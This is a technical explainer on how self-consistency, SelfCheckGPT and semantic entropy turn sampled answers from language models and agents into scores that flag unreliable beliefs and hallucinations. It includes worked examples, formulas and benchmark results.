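# Self-consistency and semantic entropy as signals of unreliable beliefs in language-model agents

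## What does it mean to sample a model's belief?

A language model usually runs with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same question. Several methods for judging a model's reliability sample many answers to one question and treat greater disagreement among them as a sign that they are less reliable. The best known are self-consistency, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, which differ in how they turn the answers into a score. Researchers developed and tested all three mainly on questions with fixed answers, such as arithmetic problems or facts about people.

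Language models now also run as agents, which act in an environment (a website, a code base, a simulated room) and read the result of each step. An agent can fail because it is wrong about its environment. For example, it might treat a shut door as open or pull a lever that does nothing. Disagreement among a model's answers may reveal such mistakes, but this is much less settled than it is for factual questions.

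### Drawing answers from a distribution

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In their example, which uses a toy vocabulary of four words, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce text, a program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase, and repeats with new probabilities until it picks a special end marker.

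The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end marker. A language model therefore defines a distribution over every string that could follow a prompt, and *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) introduces the term "language model" this way. A sample is one complete answer drawn from that distribution. The full distribution is too large to write out, but we can estimate it from many samples. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a popular way to measure uncertainty about whole answers. A small number of samples gives a rough estimate. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7, ten samples will contain five to nine yeses about 92% of the time.

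The person running the model also controls how varied the draws are, through a setting called temperature. The program divides the model's raw score for each word by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and cuts that of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. At 0.1, the probability of "all" is 0.95. At 10, the four probabilities range only from 0.23 to 0.27. As the temperature approaches zero, the program takes the top word every time (greedy decoding) and every run produces the same text, leaving no disagreement to measure. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a work on tutoring systems, says that temperature "does not change what the model knows". But it does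 affect how much the answers vary, so comparing that variation across two questions makes sense only if the temperature was the same for both.

The program applies temperature to each word rather than to the whole answer, so changing the temperature can change which answer is most probable. Suppose someone asks a model which of two levers opens a door. The model answers "Neither" with probability 0.4 and starts with "The" with probability 0.6. After "The", it continues with "left lever" or "right lever" with equal probability. "Neither" is therefore the most probable answer, at 0.40 against 0.30 for each lever. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "The" to 0.69, so each lever rises to about 0.35 and "Neither" falls to 0.31. Applying the temperature to whole answers would keep the original order, but *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* notes that exact sampling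 of that kind is intractable. One-word answers keep their order, but the ranking of longer answers in the samples can depend on the temperature as well as on the model.

### A room with a door and two levers

An agent might be told to get out of a room that has a closed door, a left lever and a right lever. It pulls the left lever and reads, "You hear a click." A pillar hides the door, so the agent has to decide whether to walk to the door or try the right lever.

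Jurafsky and Martin describe a common design for such agents, called ReAct, in which the model writes out some reasoning, issues an action, reads an observation and starts again. At every turn, the program feeds the whole record, or history, back to the model as text. In the room, the history consists of the instructions, the pull and the click. All the agent's information comes from the history or the model's training.

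*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's interaction with its environment mathematically. At each turn, the model draws an action from a distribution that depends on the record so far and the last observation. A fixed function then updates the environment, which returns a new observation drawn from a distribution that depends on the action and the environment's updated state. The agent can see only one part of the environment directly, the log of the interaction. It can reach the rest only by acting, as when it queries a database that never shows its full contents.

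An agent can therefore be wrong about the state, meaning how the environment is at this moment (is the door open?), or about the rules, meaning how the environment responds to actions (which lever opens the door?). In Oh and colleagues' scheme, the rules correspond roughly to the update function together with the process that generates observations. A belief about the state can go out of date with the next pull of a lever, while a belief about the rules should last until the levers are rewired. The agent can tell whether the door is open by looking, but to find out which lever works, it has to try something, see what happens and attribute the result to the right cause. It may also be right about the state and wrong about the rules, or the reverse. For instance, it may see that the door is shut but have the levers the wrong way round. Some questions require both kinds of belief. The answer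 to "Will the door be open after you pull the right lever?" depends on what that lever does and whether the door is already open.

### Belief as a distribution of answers

For sampling methods, a belief is the probability distribution over a model's answers to a question, given a history. Suppose we add the question "Is the door open?" to the history up to the click and sample ten answers. If seven are "yes" and three are "no", we estimate the agent's belief about the door as 70% yes and 30% no, though ten samples give only a rough estimate.

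*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition. It defines a stated belief as a response sampled from the model's distribution given a question, and a belief shift as a change in that distribution after more text has accumulated in the context before the question. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted by 54.7%. So a claim about what a model believes means little without saying what the model has just read. Sampling is unnecessary when an answer fits into a single token and the probabilities are accessible. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), which simulates models discussing statements with one another, measures an agent's belief directly from the probability of each answer option.

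*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most similar to the room example. The researchers placed a model in a small grid world with walls, a key and a locked door. They wrote 38 questions about the current state ("is any door currently open?") and the results of possible moves ("will you hit a wall?"). The model answered most of them with yes, no or unknown. When the researchers repeated a question, they took the share of each reply as the model's belief. On a set of 33 difficult states, greedy decoding correctly answered 67.4% of questions about whether the key was in a neighbouring cell, while the most common of ten sampled answers was correct 97.0% of the time. This is probably because the model reasons in writing before it replies, so ten samples can follow several lines of reasoning, while greedy decoding follows only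 one.

Okcu and colleagues stress that "belief" is an operational description, not evidence of subjective experience. Even so, the word may not be useful if each answer is just a reaction to the wording of one question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They used a model's replies to some prompts to infer a single degree of belief for each case, then used that number to predict the replies to the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. This is decent evidence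 that a strong model's answer to one question carries over to related ones, although in all three areas the model was judging a fixed text and had no environment to act in.

This definition does not capture how firmly an agent holds a belief. An agent that has seen the left lever work twice and one that has seen it work forty times may both answer "left" in nine samples out of ten, yet a single failure should change the first agent's belief much more than the second's. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) makes the general point that a current prediction does not reveal how the belief behind it will respond to new evidence. In one of its experiments, the researchers implanted a belief by editing a model's internal activations. Sixteen observations undid the belief in two models with 8 billion parameters, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. A belief measured this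 way also need not determine what the agent does. Okcu and colleagues examined three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When they asked the model separately, it correctly reported in all three cases that the way was blocked.

### Why scatter should mean ignorance

All the sampling methods rest on one assumption, which *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) states. If a model learned about something in training, its sampled answers are likely to be similar and contain consistent facts, but if it is making the facts up, the samples are likely to diverge and may contradict one another. This is because training on many texts that agree about a fact concentrates probability on one answer. Without such texts, the probability is spread over many plausible answers, so repeated samples differ.

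In the room, an agent that has not yet touched a lever should name the left one in about half its samples and the right one in the other half. If its training biases it towards one lever, however, it will repeat that guess as consistently as it would a fact.

Scatter in sampled answers can also come from something other than ignorance. Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model has not learned and could be reduced with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or missing evidence. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as variability that further training cannot remove. For example, if the right lever opens the door at random on half of all pulls, an agent that knows this should still split its answers evenly when asked whether the next pull will work.

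Entropy can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty exactly, at least in theory. It measures spread, and is zero when one answer has all the probability and one bit when two answers share it equally. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, which applies to several models that are all consistent with the same training data. The entropy of the models' averaged prediction equals the average of their individual entropies (the aleatoric part) plus a term for how far the models differ from one another (the epistemic part). If two models both assign 50% to "yes" and 50% to "no" for the next pull, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one assigns 100% to "yes" and the other 100% to "no", the average is still 50% each and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

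A deployed language model is a single model, so the second term is zero. As Lin and colleagues point out, the formula then counts all the variation in the model's answers as aleatoric, even when missing knowledge causes it. Ten samples from one model cannot show whether the variation is aleatoric or comes from missing knowledge.

For agents, the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear. The agent couldn't learn from more training whether the door behind the pillar opened, so from its perspective the uncertainty is aleatoric. But it can walk round the pillar and look. Lin and colleagues make the same observation about unreliable tools, which an agent can query again or check against another source. The distinction still matters in practice, because an agent should ask a clarifying question when a request is unclear and look something up when it's missing a fact.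 A single disagreement score isn't enough to determine which of these it should do.

### Grading a warning signal

Researchers usually test whether disagreement tracks error with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a model answers five questions, with ten samples each, and the disagreement score is the share of samples that differ from the most common answer. The two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.2, and the three right ones score 0.0, 0.1 and 0.3. The wrong answer at 0.6 scores above all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.2 scores above two of them. The ranking is therefore correct for five of the six pairs of wrong and right answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking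 would get 1. A tied pair counts as half correct. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change the AUROC.

Calibration instead requires, for example, that about 70% of the answers to which a method assigns 70% confidence are right. Lin and colleagues note that a calibrated method can still be useless. If a method assigns every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy, it is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

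Stated confidence and prediction error are alternatives to disagreement. Stated confidence is the probability the model reports when asked how sure it is. It takes very little compute, whereas measuring disagreement takes many runs, but Oh and colleagues criticize stated confidence for lacking theoretical grounding. Prediction error, or surprise, is the gap between what the model predicted and what the agent then observed, often computed as the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to that observation. It can be measured only after the agent acts, while disagreement can be measured before.

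## How do the three methods turn samples into a score?

Each method compares sampled answers and then combines the results into one number. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) separate these steps into an operator, which scores whether two answers express the same fact, and an aggregator, which combines those scores. They made this division for semantic entropy and related methods, but it also fits self-consistency and SelfCheckGPT.

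The same ten samples can illustrate all three methods. Suppose the agent in the room has pulled the left lever and read about the click, and we ask it ten times which lever opens the door. It names the left lever six times and the right lever three times, and once it answers that neither works. Some of the matching answers are worded differently, such as "The left one" and "It's the left lever".

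### A vote over final answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed self-consistency mainly as a way to get better answers from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The program samples many chains of reasoning instead of producing one by greedy decoding, then extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. They hypothesized that several lines of reasoning can lead to the right answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different answers.

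In one of their examples, a 60-mile bike trip has two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between them. Greedy decoding left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. One sampled chain subtracted both distances from 60, another placed the second stop at mile 45, and both arrived at 25.

If m samples end in the answers a₁ to aₘ, the method returns the most common answer among them. The count doesn't include the reasoning. In the room, the agent might take the click for a latch opening in one sample and guess from the order in which the instructions list the levers in another, but both samples count as votes for "left". "Left" wins with six votes out of ten, so the agreement score is 0.6.

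Giving more probable chains more weight did not improve on a plain vote when Wang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with Google's PaLM-540B model. The plain vote got 74.4% of the problems right. Weighting each chain by its length-normalised probability (the geometric mean of its token probabilities) gave 74.1%, because the model assigned similar values to all its chains. Weighting by raw probability gave only 59.9%, not much above the 56.5% of greedy decoding, presumably because a chain's raw probability shrinks with every extra token, so a few short chains can outweigh all the others.

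As a side result, Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples that gave the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and they suggested treating a low share as a sign of low confidence. They drew 40 samples per question, although 5 or 10 gave most of the gain in accuracy.

Self-consistency needs answers from a fixed set. In these experiments, the program looked for the phrase "The answer is" and kept the text after it, or only the first number after it for arithmetic problems. Without this step, "The left one" and "It's the left lever" would count as votes for different answers.

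### One sentence against other samples

SelfCheckGPT is for text that is too long to vote on, such as a biography. The model writes a main response and then N more responses to the same prompt. *SelfCheckGPT* used temperature 0 for the main response and temperature 1 for twenty samples. Each sentence of the main response gets its own score, which should be near 0 if the samples support it and near 1 if the model made it up. The method's five variants differ in how they compare a sentence with a sample.

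Prompting is the simplest method to describe. The program shows a language model one sample at a time and asks whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average over all N samples. If the agent's main answer is "The left lever opens the door", six of our ten samples support it and the score is 0.4. For "The right lever opens the door", the score would be 0.7.

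The entailment variant uses a smaller model trained for natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The program takes the model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction, zₑ and z꜀, and computes

P(contradict) = exp(z꜀) / (exp(zₑ) + exp(z꜀)),

then averages this over the samples. The formula leaves out the "neither" option, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. But a sample that never mentions the point would normally fall under "neither", and here it gets whatever value the two remaining scores happen to produce. Prompting has a different problem with such samples. A passage that doesn't mention a fact doesn't support it, so the right reply is "No", which counts as heavily as a contradiction. A true but rarely mentioned detail in a biography can therefore look invented.

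In the text-similarity variant, the program finds the sentence in each sample that most resembles the one under test. Writing rᵢ for the tested sentence, sₖⁿ for sentence k of sample n, and B for a similarity measure called BERTScore, the score is

S(i) = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ maxₖ B(rᵢ, sₖⁿ).

This choice is risky for the room because "The left lever opens the door" and "The right lever opens the door" differ by one word and would look very similar.

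The question-answering variant turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions. A separate system answers each question using the main response, then again using each sample. The basic score is the share of samples that lead to a different answer from the main response, averaged over the questions. A refined version also accounts for how answerable each question is.

The n-gram variant uses no judge. It fits a simple word-counting model to the samples and the main response together, and the score is the average negative log-probability of the sentence's tokens under that model. Suppose every answer in the room is a single word and the main response is "left". "Left" then makes up 7 of the 11 words, so the score is −ln(7/11) = 0.45. If the main response were "neither", it would make up 2 of the 11 words and the score would be 1.70. These scores have no upper limit, so we can't compare them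 with the other variants' scores.

SelfCheckGPT doesn't compare the samples with one another, so its prompting version gives "left" a score of 0.4 whether the other four samples all name the right-hand lever or give four different answers.

### Spread over meanings

Semantic entropy does take account of how the dissenting samples divide. It starts from the idea that entropy over exact wordings is misleading. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94 nats, the same as for "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with the same probabilities. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural; one bit is 0.69 nats.) Treating "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer with probability 0.9 lowers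 the entropy to 0.33 nats.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe the version of semantic entropy now in general use. They sample ten answers at temperature 1. They also sample one answer at temperature 0.1, treat it as the model's best attempt, and check whether it is correct.

The program then groups the ten answers by meaning, treating two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. It checks entailment in the context of the question, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" but entails nothing on its own. The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group, adds it to a group if the two answers entail each other, and otherwise starts a new group. Either an NLI model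 or a general language model such as GPT-3.5 can check the entailment.

Each group Cᵢ now needs a probability. If the token probabilities are available, each sampled answer s has a length-normalised likelihood p(s), and the likelihood-weighted version uses

P(Cᵢ) = (sum of p(s) over the answers in Cᵢ) / (sum of p(s) over all sampled answers).

The discrete version just counts. If nᵢ of the M samples are in the group, then

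P(Cᵢ) = nᵢ / M.

Either way, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ).

In the room example, the discrete probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three entropy terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to 0.90 nats. For the likelihood-weighted version, suppose the ten answers all have different wordings, and each "left" answer has a likelihood of 0.5, each "right" answer 0.4 and the "neither" answer 0.2. The group probabilities become 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05, and the entropy falls to 0.76. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well. The discrete version needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with commercial models whose providers don't share the probabilities.

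In the original paper, Kuhn and colleagues estimated the entropy as the unweighted average of −ln P(Cᵢ) over the groups, so a meaning that turned up once counts as much as one that turned up six times. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives 1.34 rather than 0.90, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

The table shows what entropy adds to the agreement score.

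| How ten samples divide | Agreement score | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| all different | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Three of the rows have the same agreement score but quite different entropies. However, semantic entropy applies to the question, not a particular answer, so it is 0.90 whether the agent answers "left" or "neither". By contrast, the SelfCheckGPT score would be 0.4 for "left" and 0.9 for "neither".

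Farquhar and colleagues score each claim in a paragraph separately. Sampling a sentence again doesn't work well, because the new sentence may be about the person's family where the old one was about their job. Instead, a language model splits the paragraph into factual claims and writes six questions that each claim might answer. The original model answers every question three times. The program computes the entropy over those three answers plus the claim itself, then averages over the six questions. SelfCheckGPT has difficulty with samples that don't mention the claim, and these questions are meant to avoid that by making every sample address it. But the questions sometimes miss the claim, and the researchers call question generation the main cause of the procedure's mistakes.

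### What ten samples leave out

An agent can hold a rival belief that never appears in the sample. If the rival has probability q, k independent draws will all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. For example, if the agent answers "left" 90% of the time and "right" 10% of the time, about 35% of ten-sample tests will show complete agreement. With five samples the figure is 59%, and it takes 29 samples to bring it below 5%.

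The estimated entropy is also too low on average. For that 90/10 belief, the true value is 0.33 nats, but estimates from ten samples average 0.27. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the shortfall on real models. It took the likelihood-weighted entropy from 100 samples as the true value and found that the discrete version was lower at the usual sample sizes. *SENECA* (2026) notes that about ten samples is usual, partly because generating and comparing answers takes a lot of computation.

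McCabe and colleagues borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers who have counted the species in a sample want to know how many they missed. The clue is the number of species seen only once. If f₁ of the groups have a single member and there are n samples, the Good–Turing estimate of how much the sample covers is 1 − f₁/n. In the room, only "neither" occurs once, so the estimate is 0.9. The Chao–Shen formula multiplies each group's share by this coverage, to get pᵢ′, and divides each term of the entropy by the chance that such a group would show up in the sample at all:

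H = −Σᵢ pᵢ′ ln pᵢ′ / (1 − (1 − pᵢ′)ⁿ).

For our ten samples, the result is 1.06 nats instead of 0.90. Most of the increase comes from the single "neither", because a meaning that appears only once suggests that there are others we haven't sampled.

McCabe and colleagues' estimator replaces the Good–Turing coverage with one that also uses the strength of entailment between answers. On a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error across five models ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 for the plain discrete score and from 0.69 to 0.83 for their estimator. However, the Chao–Shen correction does nothing when all ten samples agree, because no group then has a single member, so the estimated coverage is complete and the entropy stays at zero. The correction therefore can't help in the 35% of cases in which the rival belief is missing from the samples.

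Another option is to vary the number of samples by prompt. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates the entropy with a margin of error and draws more samples for prompts where that margin is still wide.

In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) use the probabilities of the sampled answers to calculate how much probability belongs to answers that weren't sampled. In their example, the model is asked for whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial". Five sampled strings name George VI (in two spellings), Queen Elizabeth, Queen Elizabeth II and Edward VIII. Their total probability is 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in the other, divided among them in the same proportions. Likelihood-weighted semantic entropy divides by the total, so it is about 1.55 bits in both cases (the paper prints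 2, but its formula gives 1.55). Their method keeps the missing 0.2 or 0.6 and spreads it evenly over all the meanings, including one for "anything else", which gives scores of 1.83 and 2.20 bits. This makes sense for short answers, which is what they tested. With sentence-long answers, nearly all the probability lies on strings outside the sample, often rewordings of sampled ones, so the missing share would be a poor measure of the model's uncertainty.

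### Where grouping goes wrong

Small samples usually make the entropy too low. Grouping errors can raise or lower it, and by more. If the program wrongly splits our six "left" answers into groups of four and two, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28. If it puts "neither" in with "left", the entropy falls to 0.61.

Splitting happens because two-way entailment requires each answer to imply every detail of the other. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples answered "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a worse case. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model named Canberra in nearly every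 sample, but several samples added invented details about its region or history. The short answers did not entail those details, and the entropy was close to its maximum. In a sense the score did reflect real confabulation, but about the added details rather than the capital. The remedy was to extract a short answer from each sample before grouping, which makes semantic entropy similar to self-consistency.

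Hoche and colleagues built 1,000 pairs of correct answers, one short and one long, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. NLI models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn each answer into a vector and compare the vectors, make the opposite error and rate contradictory answers as similar. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, the average similarity between the two versions was 0.91. NLI models also sometimes merge answers that differ in meaning. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs that one such model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

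The order of the samples can also affect the score. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that methods of this type make the strong assumption that sameness of meaning divides the answers into separate classes. That requires sameness to be transitive: if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. An imperfect entailment model doesn't guarantee this. Suppose A and C both match B but not each other. A program that starts with B puts all three in one group and reports an entropy of zero. If it starts with A, C gets its own group and the entropy is 0.64 nats. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say they rarely saw it in practice.

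They also checked the grouping by hand on 300 cases from each of two question sets, and it was right about 93% and 95% of the time. At a temperature of 1.5, accuracy fell to 61% in a check of 100 cases, because many of the answers were nonsensical strings of words from the prompt. Raising the temperature therefore affects the score both by spreading out the answers and by making them harder to group.

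Researchers have tried several fixes. For the paragraph version, Farquhar and colleagues use a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would group "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it would also match "1998" with "2 October 1998", so the groups could depend on which answer came first. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues keep "Queen Elizabeth" and "Queen Elizabeth II" in separate groups but record that the second entails the first. They then split the probability of "Queen Elizabeth" equally between Elizabeth II and any other Elizabeth.

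Hoche and colleagues replace the comparison model. They sampled answers to general-knowledge questions from one model, had a second model mark them right or wrong, and trained an encoder to place right answers to the same question close together and wrong answers far from right ones. The encoder reads the question along with the answer, so it can learn which part of the answer matters. It processes each answer once, while comparing every pair of ten answers in both directions takes 90 checks. Using the encoder in semantic entropy and similar methods improved detection in 120 of 126 settings. The approach is limited by its assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is true for the capital of France but not for a question such as "Name a lever in this room".

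### Estimating the entropy in one pass

Sampling multiplies the computation needed for each question by five to ten. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by predicting the entropy from the model's internal activations. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes one hidden state as its input.

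To train the probe, the researchers run the model on a question with greedy decoding and store a hidden state. They then sample ten answers to the same question at temperature 1 and compute the discrete semantic entropy. After doing this for many questions, they label each entropy "high" or "low", choosing the cut-off that keeps the values in each group as close as possible to that group's average. They then fit a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and converts it into a probability that the entropy is high. They don't need to know the right answers to the questions.

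Once trained, a probe needs only one run of the model to produce a score. Kossen and colleagues tested probes that read the hidden state at the end of the answer and at the end of the question. A probe at the end of the question could detect that an agent is unsure before it starts to answer. The probes were worse than full sampling at detecting errors, but they carried over to new question sets better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct.

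A probe reproduces some of the errors in the score it is trained to predict. Chance omissions in the ten samples may average out over a large training set, but systematic grouping errors will not. If long answers are always split into too many groups, the probe will learn to associate long answers with high entropy. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, that question will be labelled "low entropy" in the training data.

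### Other ways to compute the score

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) keeps the groups but replaces ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy, −ln Σᵢ P(Cᵢ)². The sum of squares is the probability that two random draws have the same meaning. In the room example, where the groups have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so the entropy is 0.78 nats. Rare answers contribute little to the sum, so this score depends less than ordinary entropy on whether they happened to be sampled. Before computing the entropy, the method also adjusts the probability of each sampled answer according to how sensitive that probability is to small disturbances.

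*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) makes a bigger change to handle cases where all the samples land in one group. Semantic entropy is always zero in these cases, so it can't distinguish a well-founded answer from a wrong one that the model repeats every time. The new method uses the raw scores that the model gives to words before converting those scores to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so two words with raw scores of 10 and 8 get the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as two words with scores of 2 and 0. Ma and colleagues argue that the lost information matters because raw scores tend to be higher on material that resembles the training data.

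Ma and colleagues define an answer's energy as minus the average raw score of its tokens. A group's score is the total energy of its members divided by the number of samples, and lower means more certain. If every token in our ten answers had a raw score of 20, "left" would get −12, "right" −6 and "neither" −2. The method therefore gives each answer its own score, which combines its share of the samples with the level of the raw scores. On questions where all samples fell into one group, it reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, while semantic entropy always gets 0.5. The gain is modest, and the theory behind the method is shaky. Adding the same constant to every raw score changes neither the probabilities nor the usual training objective, so training does not directly tie the overall level to what the model knows. Each model has to be tested to see whether the level is informative, and Ma and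 colleagues tested two.

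## How well do the methods detect wrong answers to factual questions?

The papers that introduced the three methods appeared between 2022 and 2024 and tested older models. The methods became standard because of those results, but comparisons from 2025 and 2026 better show how well they work today.

### Accuracy gains from voting

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on four language models with 20 to 540 billion parameters, comparing a vote over 40 samples with a single greedy chain of reasoning. Voting raised the accuracy of the largest model, PaLM-540B, by 18 percentage points on GSM8K, from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems), and from 79.0% to 86.6% on SVAMP (elementary word problems). Gains on commonsense questions were smaller. Accuracy rose from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, with questions such as "Is Albany, Georgia the most populous US Albany?", and from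 85.2% to 88.7% on the harder part of a school science test called ARC.

Voting raised the arithmetic scores of the weakest model, UL2-20B, by only 3 to 7 points. The model scored 0% with or without voting when asked to join the last letters of four words, since voting can't select an answer that the model never gives.

Better accuracy from voting is not evidence that agreement detects errors. Suppose a model's most common answer appears in six of ten samples on every question, and that answer is right for 80% of the questions. A single sample is right at most 56% of the time, so voting raises accuracy by at least 24 percentage points. But the agreement score is 0.6 for every question, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Conversely, if a model's samples all agree when its answer is right and scatter when it is wrong, voting may add nothing while the agreement score detects every error.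 Wang and colleagues' only evidence that agreement detects errors was a graph of agreement against accuracy on GSM8K.

### Sentences in GPT-3's biographies

*SelfCheckGPT* tested error detection directly. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. They marked 40% as major errors (unrelated to the real subject), 33% as minor errors and 27% as accurate. Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences, and their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 for the three labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

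The results use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which is high if a method can flag most of the target sentences without flagging many others. Unlike AUROC's chance level, AUC-PR's is the share of target sentences in the data, so random flagging already scores 73 out of 100 at finding wrong sentences. The last column of the table covers the harder task of finding major errors in passages that GPT-3 had not entirely invented.

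| Method | Wrong sentences | Accurate sentences | Major errors in partly true passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 27.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 38.9 |
| Text similarity | 82.0 | 44.2 | 46.0 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 40.1 |
| n-gram (rarest word) | 85.6 | 58.5 | 41.0 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 66.1 | 45.2 |
| Prompting | 93.4 | 67.1 | 53.2 |

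Prompting and entailment were clearly the best at finding wrong sentences. The other three variants were roughly level with GPT-3's own token probabilities. A baseline that used only the least probable token in each sentence scored 87.5 on wrong sentences, higher than any of those three variants.

The researchers also tested the prompting variant with the samples replaced by the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This barely changed its score on wrong sentences (93.6) but raised its score on the harder task from 53.2 to 65.3. Samples worked about as well as a reference text when most sentences were wrong, but much worse for finding the major errors in a partly true passage.

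Prompting takes a lot of computation. A typical passage has eight sentences, so checking each sentence against 20 samples takes 160 calls to the judging model, in addition to generating the samples. But four samples worked nearly as well as 20. The correlation between the method's scores for whole passages and the human scores was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20.

### Semantic entropy on five question sets

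Farquhar and colleagues tried to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D.

They tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 400 questions from each of five sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP. Some sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld the passages because the models made too few mistakes with them.

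Semantic entropy detected wrong answers better, on average, than three other scores. Naive entropy is the entropy over exact wordings. For P(True), the model sees its own sampled answers and some worked examples, and the score is the probability it gives to the main answer being true. Embedding regression is a probe trained on the model's final hidden state to predict whether the answer is right. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for naive entropy and 0.687 for embedding regression. The regression did even worse when it was trained on a different question set from the one it was tested on.

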